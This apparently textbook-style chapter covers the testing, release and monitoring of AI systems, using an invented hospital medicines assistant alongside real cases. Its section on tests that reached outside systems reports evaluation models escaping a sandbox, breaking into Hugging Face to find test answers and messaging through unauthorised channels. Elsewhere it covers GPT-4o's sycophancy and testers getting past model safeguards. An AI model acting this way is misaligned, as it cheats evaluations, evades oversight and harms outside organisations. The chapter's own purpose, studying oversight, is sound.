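The hospital now has results from an automated run, a red-team exercise and a trial with users, and somebody has to read them together. NIST tried this in a pilot called ARIA 0.1, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three harmless tasks, each partly a stand-in for something more serious:

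- **TV Spoilers:** discuss a television series without giving away the plot. The spoilers represent private or dangerous information.
- **Meal Planner:** suggest meals that respect a person's diet. This represents the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder:** help plan a trip. This represents the risk that a system states false information with confidence.

Each task had a guardrail, a rule about what the application should share and withhold. Releasing prohibited information and withholding permitted information both counted as violations, so an application could not score well by refusing everything.

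NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, it used three fixed prompts about television, eight about meals and five about travel. One was a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with nut allergies. In red teaming, people tried to break the guardrails, for example by getting driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers had an ordinary goal, such as planning a meal they might cook, and could send as many messages as they liked. This was more natural than using fixed prompts, but the testers were still completing assigned tasks for NIST, so it was closer to a user study than to observing people's everyday use.

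Afterwards, field testers rated the information on seven-point scales, such as inaccurate to accurate. They also reported whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. The questions about cooking and travel come closest to measuring what people do next, though they record only intentions. Red-teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and whether it was obvious when an attack had worked.

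Seven annotators then made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues, in five categories. The largest category was risk, with 964 judgements by four annotators. NIST's *ARIA Annotation* shows that they began by judging whether the application had violated its guardrail. In 223 cases, they did not make this judgement because of an earlier answer. In the other 741, they found a violation in 185 (25%), found none in 445 (60%), and could not tell in 111 (15%).

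NIST lists a separate set of 267 calibrated judgements, with 49 violations, 218 non-violations and none undecided. These totals do not show how often two annotators reached the same verdict on the same dialogue. The 15% of undecided judgements suggest that the rules were hard to apply, even to something as simple as a spoiler. The hospital should report its pharmacists' agreement case by case, as it did for red-teaming.

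### How CoRIx combines the scores

NIST used the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) to combine the annotations and questionnaires. The index is meant to measure how well an application keeps working across realistic settings. It is a tree of measurements, with answers to individual questions at the bottom and each level above summarising the one below. Every score runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and presents three example trees, based on 19 field testers, 51 red-teamers and annotations of 196 sessions.

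The meal planner's field-testing score shows how the calculation works:

1. Field testers' answers to five questions scored 1.67, 2.03, 3.59, 1.67 and 3.33. The tree takes the median, 2.03.
2. Annotators' scores on seven questions have a mean of 3.56.
3. The mean of 2.03 and 3.56 is 2.80, the score for field testing.
4. The overall score is the maximum of the scores for the three testing levels. Model testing scored 6.30 and red-teaming 3.39, so the overall score is 6.30.

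The same rules reproduce NIST's scores for the other two applications. For red-teaming, the tree uses means throughout. Model testing uses a script, which cannot fill in a questionnaire, so it has only annotators' scores.

| | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
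| Overall (the maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each column describes a different application doing a different task, so the scores cannot be meaningfully compared across columns to show, for example, that the meal planner is riskier than the travel planner. The scores also have no margins of error, which is why Greenberg and colleagues use them to describe the applications rather than rank them.

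Reading down a column is more useful. The meal planner looked much worse with fixed prompts than with people, but the television application looked worse with people. A hospital that saw only the model tests would have worried about the wrong things in both cases.

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's result: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the application handled scripted prompts badly, or the prompts did not resemble real use. The first would be alarming in a hospital, because patients might be satisfied with wrong information. But it cannot explain most of the gap, because the annotators' own average fell from 6.30 in model testing to 2.84 in field testing on the five questions they answered at both levels. The samples were small, so chance may also have contributed.

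For the television application, field testers' answers scored 0 for revealing spoilers, the lowest possible risk, but 5 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. The hospital could get a similar result from an assistant that refers too many questions to the phone line.

This example also shows how much the choice of summary matters. The median of the five answers is 5, so the good result on spoilers doesn't affect it. If the tree used the mean instead, the testers' score would fall to 3.33 and the field testing score to about 3.46. Red-teaming would then determine the overall score, which would drop to 3.55.

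Taking the maximum score at the top of the tree is a sensible precaution, since a good result in one kind of test cannot cancel a bad one in another. But it also means that an unreliable score from a small sample can become the overall score. Lower down, the averages give padding in an answer the same weight as a broken guardrail, though padding is less dangerous to a patient. The hospital could use the tree to display its evidence, but it should keep dangerous answers out of any average and compare them directly with its limit. NIST says it plans to explore weights and uncertainty measures, and that it published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations on 18 September 2026.

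### Consent and real-world testing in the EU

Developers can answer some questions about a system only by testing it with users who have real problems, and those users can be harmed. As adopted in 2024, Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets providers of systems intended for the high-risk uses in Annex III test them in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. The provider must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and register the test in an EU database. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the provider can treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit permission. A test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it once by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the provider must report serious incidents.

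Participants must normally give informed consent under Article 61. The provider tells them the purpose, the expected duration and any possible inconvenience, and gives them a copy of the dated consent. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. A narrow exception applies to law enforcement, where asking for consent would sometimes prevent the test.

Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's outputs. A ranking of job applicants can meet this requirement because a recruiter can disregard it. The requirement is much harder to meet when the system advises patients, because a patient who has swallowed a second tablet cannot undo it. A pharmacist would have to check each answer before the patient saw it, but then the test would no longer show what happens when nobody checks.

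If the medicines assistant is a medical device, a study that used it to guide real patients' treatment could also come under the EU's separate rules on clinical investigations. The hospital's trial avoids much of this problem because nobody's treatment depends on the answers, but the planted errors complicate consent. Warning participants about the errors would make them more suspicious than real patients would be. The hospital can ask participants to agree to staff withholding some details until the end, have an ethics committee approve this, and explain the error before anyone goes home. It should also avoid planting errors about medicines that the participant takes.

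### Tests that reached outside systems

Realistic testing carries a different risk when an AI system can take actions. To test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, developers give it tools and a target inside a sandbox, a set of computers isolated from everything else. Capable models, realistic tools and reduced safeguards make the test more informative, but also more dangerous if the isolation fails.

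OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation gained access to the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data. No person had directed them to do this. The models were mainly trying to cheat by finding answers to the test. They also exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

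Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems, the earliest in April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. OpenAI reported that a configuration mistake at Irregular, an outside testing company, gave OpenAI's models access to the public internet after testers had told the models they had none.

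OpenAI had protected these tests less than its public products. It already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. Some staff had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how extensive the problem was.

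OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also isolating tests more strictly and clarifying who can stop a run or approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because the models kept trying impossible tasks, the company is also training them to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

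Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built that blocks an attempt to escape a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Fortune (2026), the company also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its systems and moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

Stronger isolation makes it harder to learn how a model would behave with open internet access. Testing without safeguards is also unrealistic. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Developers therefore need to test the bare model under strict isolation to learn what it could do, and separately test the finished product to learn what it is likely to do in use.

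The hospital's assistant only writes replies, so a test of it is very unlikely to end this way. If the company later lets it order repeat prescriptions, staff should connect the test version to a dummy ordering system, check that no order can reach a real pharmacy, and name someone who can stop the test at once.

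## Deciding whether to release

In the invented hospital case, the executives have results from an automated run, a red-team exercise and a trial with former patients, and must now decide whether to release the system. NIST's 2023 framework covers this step in MANAGE 1, the first part of its Manage function. An organisation determines whether the system achieves its intended purpose and whether to proceed. It ranks the documented risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, then plans to reduce, avoid, transfer (to an insurer, for example) or accept the most important ones. It also documents the remaining risks to buyers and users.

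### From results to a decision

Staff first put each result next to the limit that the executives approved before testing. Suppose the page looks like this:

| What staff measured | Limit | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers about missed doses of blood thinners | 1 in 1,000 | None in 3,150 | Yes, at 95% confidence |
| Dangerous answers on other subjects | 1 in 1,000 | None in 1,000 | Not shown |
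| Dangerous answers that red-teamers could reproduce | None | None in 600 conversations | Yes |
| Questions referred to the phone line | 15% | 12% of 1,000 | Yes |
| Carers' conversations that revealed a private medicine | None set | 6 of 500 | Nothing to compare it with |
| People who filled the pill box wrongly | Fewer than with the leaflet and phone line | 21%, against 29% | Yes, though the gap could be as small as 1 point |

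The 1,000 safe answers on other subjects rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, so staff would need to ask about 2,000 more questions to show that the assistant meets the limit on those subjects.

The result for carers is hard to judge because nobody set a limit for it. Six in 500 sounds low, and an executive who wants to launch will say so. The hospital can avoid the risk by launching without access for carers, and then it doesn't have to settle whether six in 500 is acceptable.

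Staff also list what nobody tested, and this list belongs on the same page as the results. They don't know whether patients who get used to the assistant will stop checking with a pharmacist, or how it will affect waiting times on the phone line.

If 4,800 patients go home in a year and half of them use the assistant, cutting the share who make a mistake with their tablets from 29% to 21% would mean about 190 fewer patients making one, with a margin of error from about 20 to 360. On the hospital's most pessimistic assumptions, an assistant exactly at its limit would cause about 0.08 serious injuries a year through advice on blood thinners, or one in 12 years. Most mistakes with tablets do no harm, so the executives can't simply subtract one figure from the other. They have to make a judgement and write down their reasons.

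The hospital could release the assistant fully, restrict its release, do more work on it or abandon it. A restricted release seems best here. For six months, 200 patients from two wards would use the assistant, without access for carers and with a pharmacist on the phone line all night. Those patients would ask about 800 questions. Even at a rate of 3 dangerous answers in 1,000, the assistant would give them two or three dangerous answers, compared with 60 a year if the whole hospital used it. Meanwhile, staff can mark the other 2,000 questions.

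The executives sign a record of the version, the conditions, the untested risks and the results that would make them withdraw the assistant. The record also needs an expiry date. Without one, a trial on two wards can become permanent because nobody gets round to ending it.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It includes the reasoning that connects test results to that conclusion, which a page of results alone leaves out. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written safety cases, and Google DeepMind's framework also calls for them.

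The hospital's main claim might be that, for six months, adults discharged from two wards can safely use the assistant at home without staff present. That claim depends on five others:

1. **The discharge letter is correct.** Pharmacists compared 200 letters with patients' records.
2. **The assistant answers correctly from the letter and the leaflets.** The evidence is the automated run and the red-team exercise.
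3. **The test questions resemble what patients ask.** Staff compared them with questions from callers to the phone line.
4. **Patients understand the answers.** The evidence is the pill-box trial.
5. **A pharmacist picks up when the assistant refers a question.** Staff checked the phone records, including at night.

The weakest step is the first one, which doesn't involve AI. Suppose the pharmacists found a wrong dose in four of the 200 letters, and one of those doses could have put the patient in hospital. The assistant would accurately repeat that dose. The automated run could not have caught this error, because it used letters that pharmacists had invented, in which the doses were correct by definition.

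Patients already receive these letters, so the assistant wouldn't create the error. But a pharmacist on the phone might question the dose, and the assistant probably wouldn't. The hospital could have a pharmacist check each letter from the two wards before the assistant can use it. At five minutes a letter, this would take about 17 hours for 200 patients.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the team responsible for it had recently completed a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A hospital that has already announced a launch date could easily make the same mistake. It should ask someone who gains nothing from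 the launch to look for flaws in each step of the argument.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI was about to update GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had many favourable test results and a vague warning that something was wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what followed.

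The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals OpenAI used to train the model. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

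Before launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's personality, general usefulness, and skills such as maths and coding. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks".

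No test in the release process measured this kind of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company also had evaluations of false content and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

The automated evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

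The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday staff knew that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI calls the launch the wrong decision. It should have given the A/B test little weight against the testers' doubts, because it had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval as evidence that the model was good. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on that test. Testers probably have vague misgivings about many versions that turn out fine, so their doubts alone did not settle the question, but the company could have held the update for a few days, asked them what felt off and written a test for it.

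OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process, would give more weight to hands-on testing, and might let volunteers try some versions early. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but each still depends on someone at the company being willing to delay a product that users like.

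### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made the opposite decision. In 2019 the city began work on Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. An investigator can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of real errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

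The city took unusual care. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can explain, and used 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out gender, nationality and age. Data protection officials and the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed and approved the project. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, also lists a human rights assessment, a data protection assessment and training to stop staff from trusting the model too much. Employees would check each flagged application, and a person would make the final decision on benefits.

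The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, still objected. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to leave out their age. In March 2022 they asked the city to end the project, arguing that such a system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with it.

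Its first tests showed bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, yet a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The choice of measure therefore determines which group the model treated worse. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would affect the groups equally. Staff reweighted past cases in the training data, which removed most of the gap between nationalities. In internal tests, the retrained model also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

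The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. (The city says the pilot ran from April to July, while Lighthouse says June to August.) The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

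Part of the problem was the training data. City staff had labelled more than half of those past cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold for flagging people too low and could easily have raised it. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias had reversed.

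The accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. According to the joint investigation, a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model. According to Lighthouse's technical account, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse is right, the city lost its best comparison just when people could be harmed.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been hard to justify continuing with a model that contained "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, but he and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it.

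The sample may have been too small to show whether the model was biased against women. Suppose men and women each sent in half of the applications, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. The 3.3-point gap would have a 95% margin of error of about ±3.6 points, so chance could explain it. That would be a reason to keep testing if the city's rule is to continue unless someone proves discrimination, but a reason to stop if the city must show that the model is fair in order to continue. The second rule suits a system that can send investigators to poor people's homes.

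Stopping also had drawbacks. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and it went back to relying on caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". His criticism is fair, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among caseworkers. But Smart Check had also failed at its main purpose, since it led to more investigations, not fewer, so there would have been little reason to keep it even without the bias.

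The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but does not include the city's reasons for stopping. It still lists better judgement and more equal treatment as advantages of the model.

### Who decides and who checks

Groot Wassink could stop Smart Check partly because he had not built it. The team had spent years on the project and saw problems to fix, while he had to defend the result to elected councillors. In the hospital, the people who run the tests should likewise report to the chief pharmacist instead of the operations director. They should also be able to attach their own comments, which nobody should edit, because a remark that the assistant "felt off" can easily disappear from a two-page summary.

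The hospital could go further and let the chief pharmacist refuse a release that the other executives want. The pharmacist may refuse too often, because people will blame them if the assistant contributes to an injury but won't thank them for the mistakes it prevents. Requiring written reasons for each refusal and a date for reconsidering it would help.

A company's board can hold the same power over a whole product line. But directors meet a few times a year and depend on managers for information, so a board that never hears directly from the testers will rarely have grounds to object.

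Outside reviewers have less to lose from an unwelcome answer. Kim and colleagues designed a review that could suit an organisation like the hospital. They distinguish an audit, which usually examines a system's results after deployment, from assurance, which also examines how people built the system and can start much earlier. The reviewer interviews everyone from executives to the people affected, scores each stage against a list of good practices, and recommends improvements. The researchers tested the review on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, then interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the review identifies problems specific to a system, but did not measure whether it leads to better decisions.

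### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testing is harder at the largest AI developers, because outsiders often see only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its models. An outsider with only the model cannot tell whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs.

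Developers have also controlled what evaluators publish. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on terms that allowed Anthropic to veto or redact the review. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but when companies can veto reviews, the published ones may be unrepresentative, because a company could allow the favourable ones and block the rest.

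Anthropic changed the terms in October, giving six METR employees company equipment, desks and access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can no longer veto the reports, though it can still require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

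OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. The table compares three of the arrangements whose details are public.

| Evaluator and company | Team | What it examines | Publication |
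|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | The company's risks, with employee-like access | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them, in training, tests and internal use | Redactions and delays possible; Apollo can explain the limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team on site for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Redactions and delays possible |

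Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats an evaluator's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. If an evaluator can publish that it never saw some logs, readers know not to assume from its silence that those logs showed no problems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out the conditions Transluce's staff will work under.

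OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators, since nobody was forcing the company to do anything, but agrees that it has not met Altman's pledge. He hopes the pilot is a step towards it.

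Evaluators' expertise matters as well as their access, and so does whether others can repeat their tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stresses both points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The six METR employees also cannot examine everything that thousands of Anthropic employees do, so they will have to choose what to examine, and a company that helps set the scope influences that choice.

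### Independent verification organisations

Both arrangements depend on a company's consent. Some US legislators want to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), expert bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe several laws and proposals:

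| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five IVOs, which assess systems against the state's standards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Became law in July 2026 | Requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | Lets the state designate IVOs, but does not make anyone use one |
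| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Would require licensed IVOs to assess large frontier developers every six months |

Kalkar and colleagues support independent verification but think that it is advancing faster than the work of designing it. Most proposals concern catastrophic risks from the most capable models, which leaves out most everyday harms. They would tie each finding to a particular system version, use and group of users, and would look at how a system is used to decide whether it needs independent verification. The same model might need it for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

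An IVO would therefore have to examine the hospital's assistant itself, with its leaflets and discharge letters, and re-examine it after a major change.

Whichever systems the law covers, an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer. Kalkar and colleagues therefore look for ways to separate the organisation that pays from the one that evaluates. They also say that IVOs should not decide for themselves which risks call for regulation. The conflict of interest they describe is real, although their proposals would create more work for evaluators and all four of them belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation.

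### Government testing before release

Governments already test some models before release, mostly by agreement with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The US government finalised a framework for this testing in August 2026, but participation is voluntary.

The UK AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation. It does research and advises ministers, but it is not a regulator. At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, leading companies agreed in principle to let governments test their models before release. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US testers used publicly known techniques and got past the model's built-in safeguards in most attempts. The institutes published this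 result about a month after the model went on sale.

In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before part of what they should check is settled. The commitments are voluntary, and hiring an auditor does not give that auditor power over a release.

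California's SB 53 is binding, but it mainly requires disclosure. A frontier model developer with revenue above $500 million a year must publish its approach to catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is not much for companies of this size.

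The developer can publish its summary on the day of release, so the public may have no time to find faults beforehand. Singer and colleagues argue that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They defend disclosure as a way to avoid both problems, because it produces the evidence for better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

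### Whether governments should be able to block a release

None of these US and UK arrangements lets a public body block a model's release because it failed a test. The main argument for such a power is that the developer gets most of the profit from a launch while other people bear much of the harm. A developer that delays may also lose customers to a less careful rival. A rule that applied to every developer would remove that pressure, at least within one country. Governments already have this power in other industries. In the US, for example, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The public seems willing to accept some delay. Kalkar and colleagues cite a poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers even if development slowed.

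Opponents can reply that AI regulators, unlike drug regulators, lack an accepted way of testing. A clinical trial measures a drug's effect on a particular disease, while a general-purpose model has no single use to test. An agency with weak tests could block safe models and approve dangerous ones, and its approval would reassure people more than it should. Delay could also harm people if the model would have helped patients or found software flaws before criminals did. A government could abuse its approval power by holding back a model because of its political answers.

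Release may also be the wrong moment to intervene. Apollo points out that a model can do serious damage inside the company long before release. The models that reached Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a ban on release would not have stopped them. Developers also change their products often. The April update was one of five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and few agencies could examine every one in time.

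Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Because this power doesn't depend on advance approval, developers don't have to wait for permission to release a model. But the Commission has to notice the problem, and nobody can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

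The objections are persuasive against licensing every model, but weaker against a narrow power to delay the release or internal use of the most capable ones when a test shows a specific danger, such as substantial help with a biological weapon. The agency would have to publish the test and the limit in advance, give its reasons and decide within a fixed number of weeks, and the developer could appeal to a court. Someone would still have to decide what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Letting the model go ahead by default would reward developers for handing over information slowly, while keeping it on hold would give the agency little reason to hurry.

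## Monitoring and retesting after release

In the invented hospital case, the executives approved one version of the assistant for two wards, using the evidence available at the time. That evidence gets weaker as patients' questions, the leaflets, the discharge letters, connected tools and the underlying model change. The assistant could therefore get worse without anyone at the hospital changing it.

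Other faults are present from the first day but appear only in real use. Post-deployment monitoring, which measures a system once it is at least partly in operation, has to find both kinds.

### Faults that appeared only in use

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three faults in its infrastructure had led to weeks of user complaints that its model Claude was getting worse. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer documents. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Testing the model before release could not have found these faults because they did not exist yet.

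OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress worked best in short conversations and could weaken in long ones. Two months later it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the figure considerably. It also added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model.

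Monitoring can also reveal misuse that looks harmless one request at a time. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. The attackers had split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm. A test that scores each request separately could miss this kind of attack.

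The companies chose which of these findings to publish. The cases show that tests before release miss serious problems, but nobody outside the companies can tell how many problems the monitoring also missed.

### NIST's study of monitoring practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by NIST's centre CAISI of the difficulties organisations face when they monitor AI. The study drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, which had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 people from a wider NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team did the same with extracts from the papers. This produced six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table gives a signal that the hospital could use for each.

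| Category | What it covers | Signal for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Dangerous answers found in a monthly review |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Share of answers that take over five seconds |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and how clear and good the output is | Share of patients who ask the same question twice within an hour |
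| Security | Weakness against attacks and misuse | Attempts to obtain another patient's discharge letter |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Conversations kept for longer than the privacy notice allows |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects downstream | Waiting times on the phone line for callers who need an interpreter |

Practitioners told NIST that they lacked trusted guidelines for monitoring and were often unsure what to measure. They also lacked correct answers to check outputs against, because those answers may arrive late, cost a lot or never exist. The hospital has this problem because nobody reports back on whether a patient took the right tablet. Records are also often scattered. In the hospital's case, the company would have the assistant's logs, the laboratory would have the model's, and the hospital would have the phone line's.

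Organisations also share little information about incidents. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and workshop participants complained that monitoring incidents depends heavily on news coverage. Some did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Companies also have little incentive to report incidents. If the assistant confuses two strengths of a drug, the hospital has no reliable way to find out whether another hospital has already seen the same error.

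Rao and colleagues recorded what practitioners find difficult but did not test which methods work. They note that human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, which could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. They also leave basic questions open, including how often to monitor.

In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) propose continuous monitoring, arguing that occasional audits cannot keep up with AI agents. They would convert evidence from many tools into pass-or-fail results and combine these into a continuously updated assessment of the whole organisation, much as security teams already do. This would work well for response times but less well for dangerous answers, because a pharmacist still has to judge many of them.

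### From a signal to a correction

During the restricted release, patients ask only about 130 questions a month, so pharmacists can read every conversation. If this goes well and the hospital opens the assistant to all its wards, patients will ask about 1,700 questions a month, and reading them all would take nearly 60 hours.

Staff choose a few signals and give each one an owner, a normal range and a review date. They compare each signal with its result from before release. In testing, the assistant referred 12% of questions to the phone line. If it now refers 19%, it has exceeded its 15% limit, and the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

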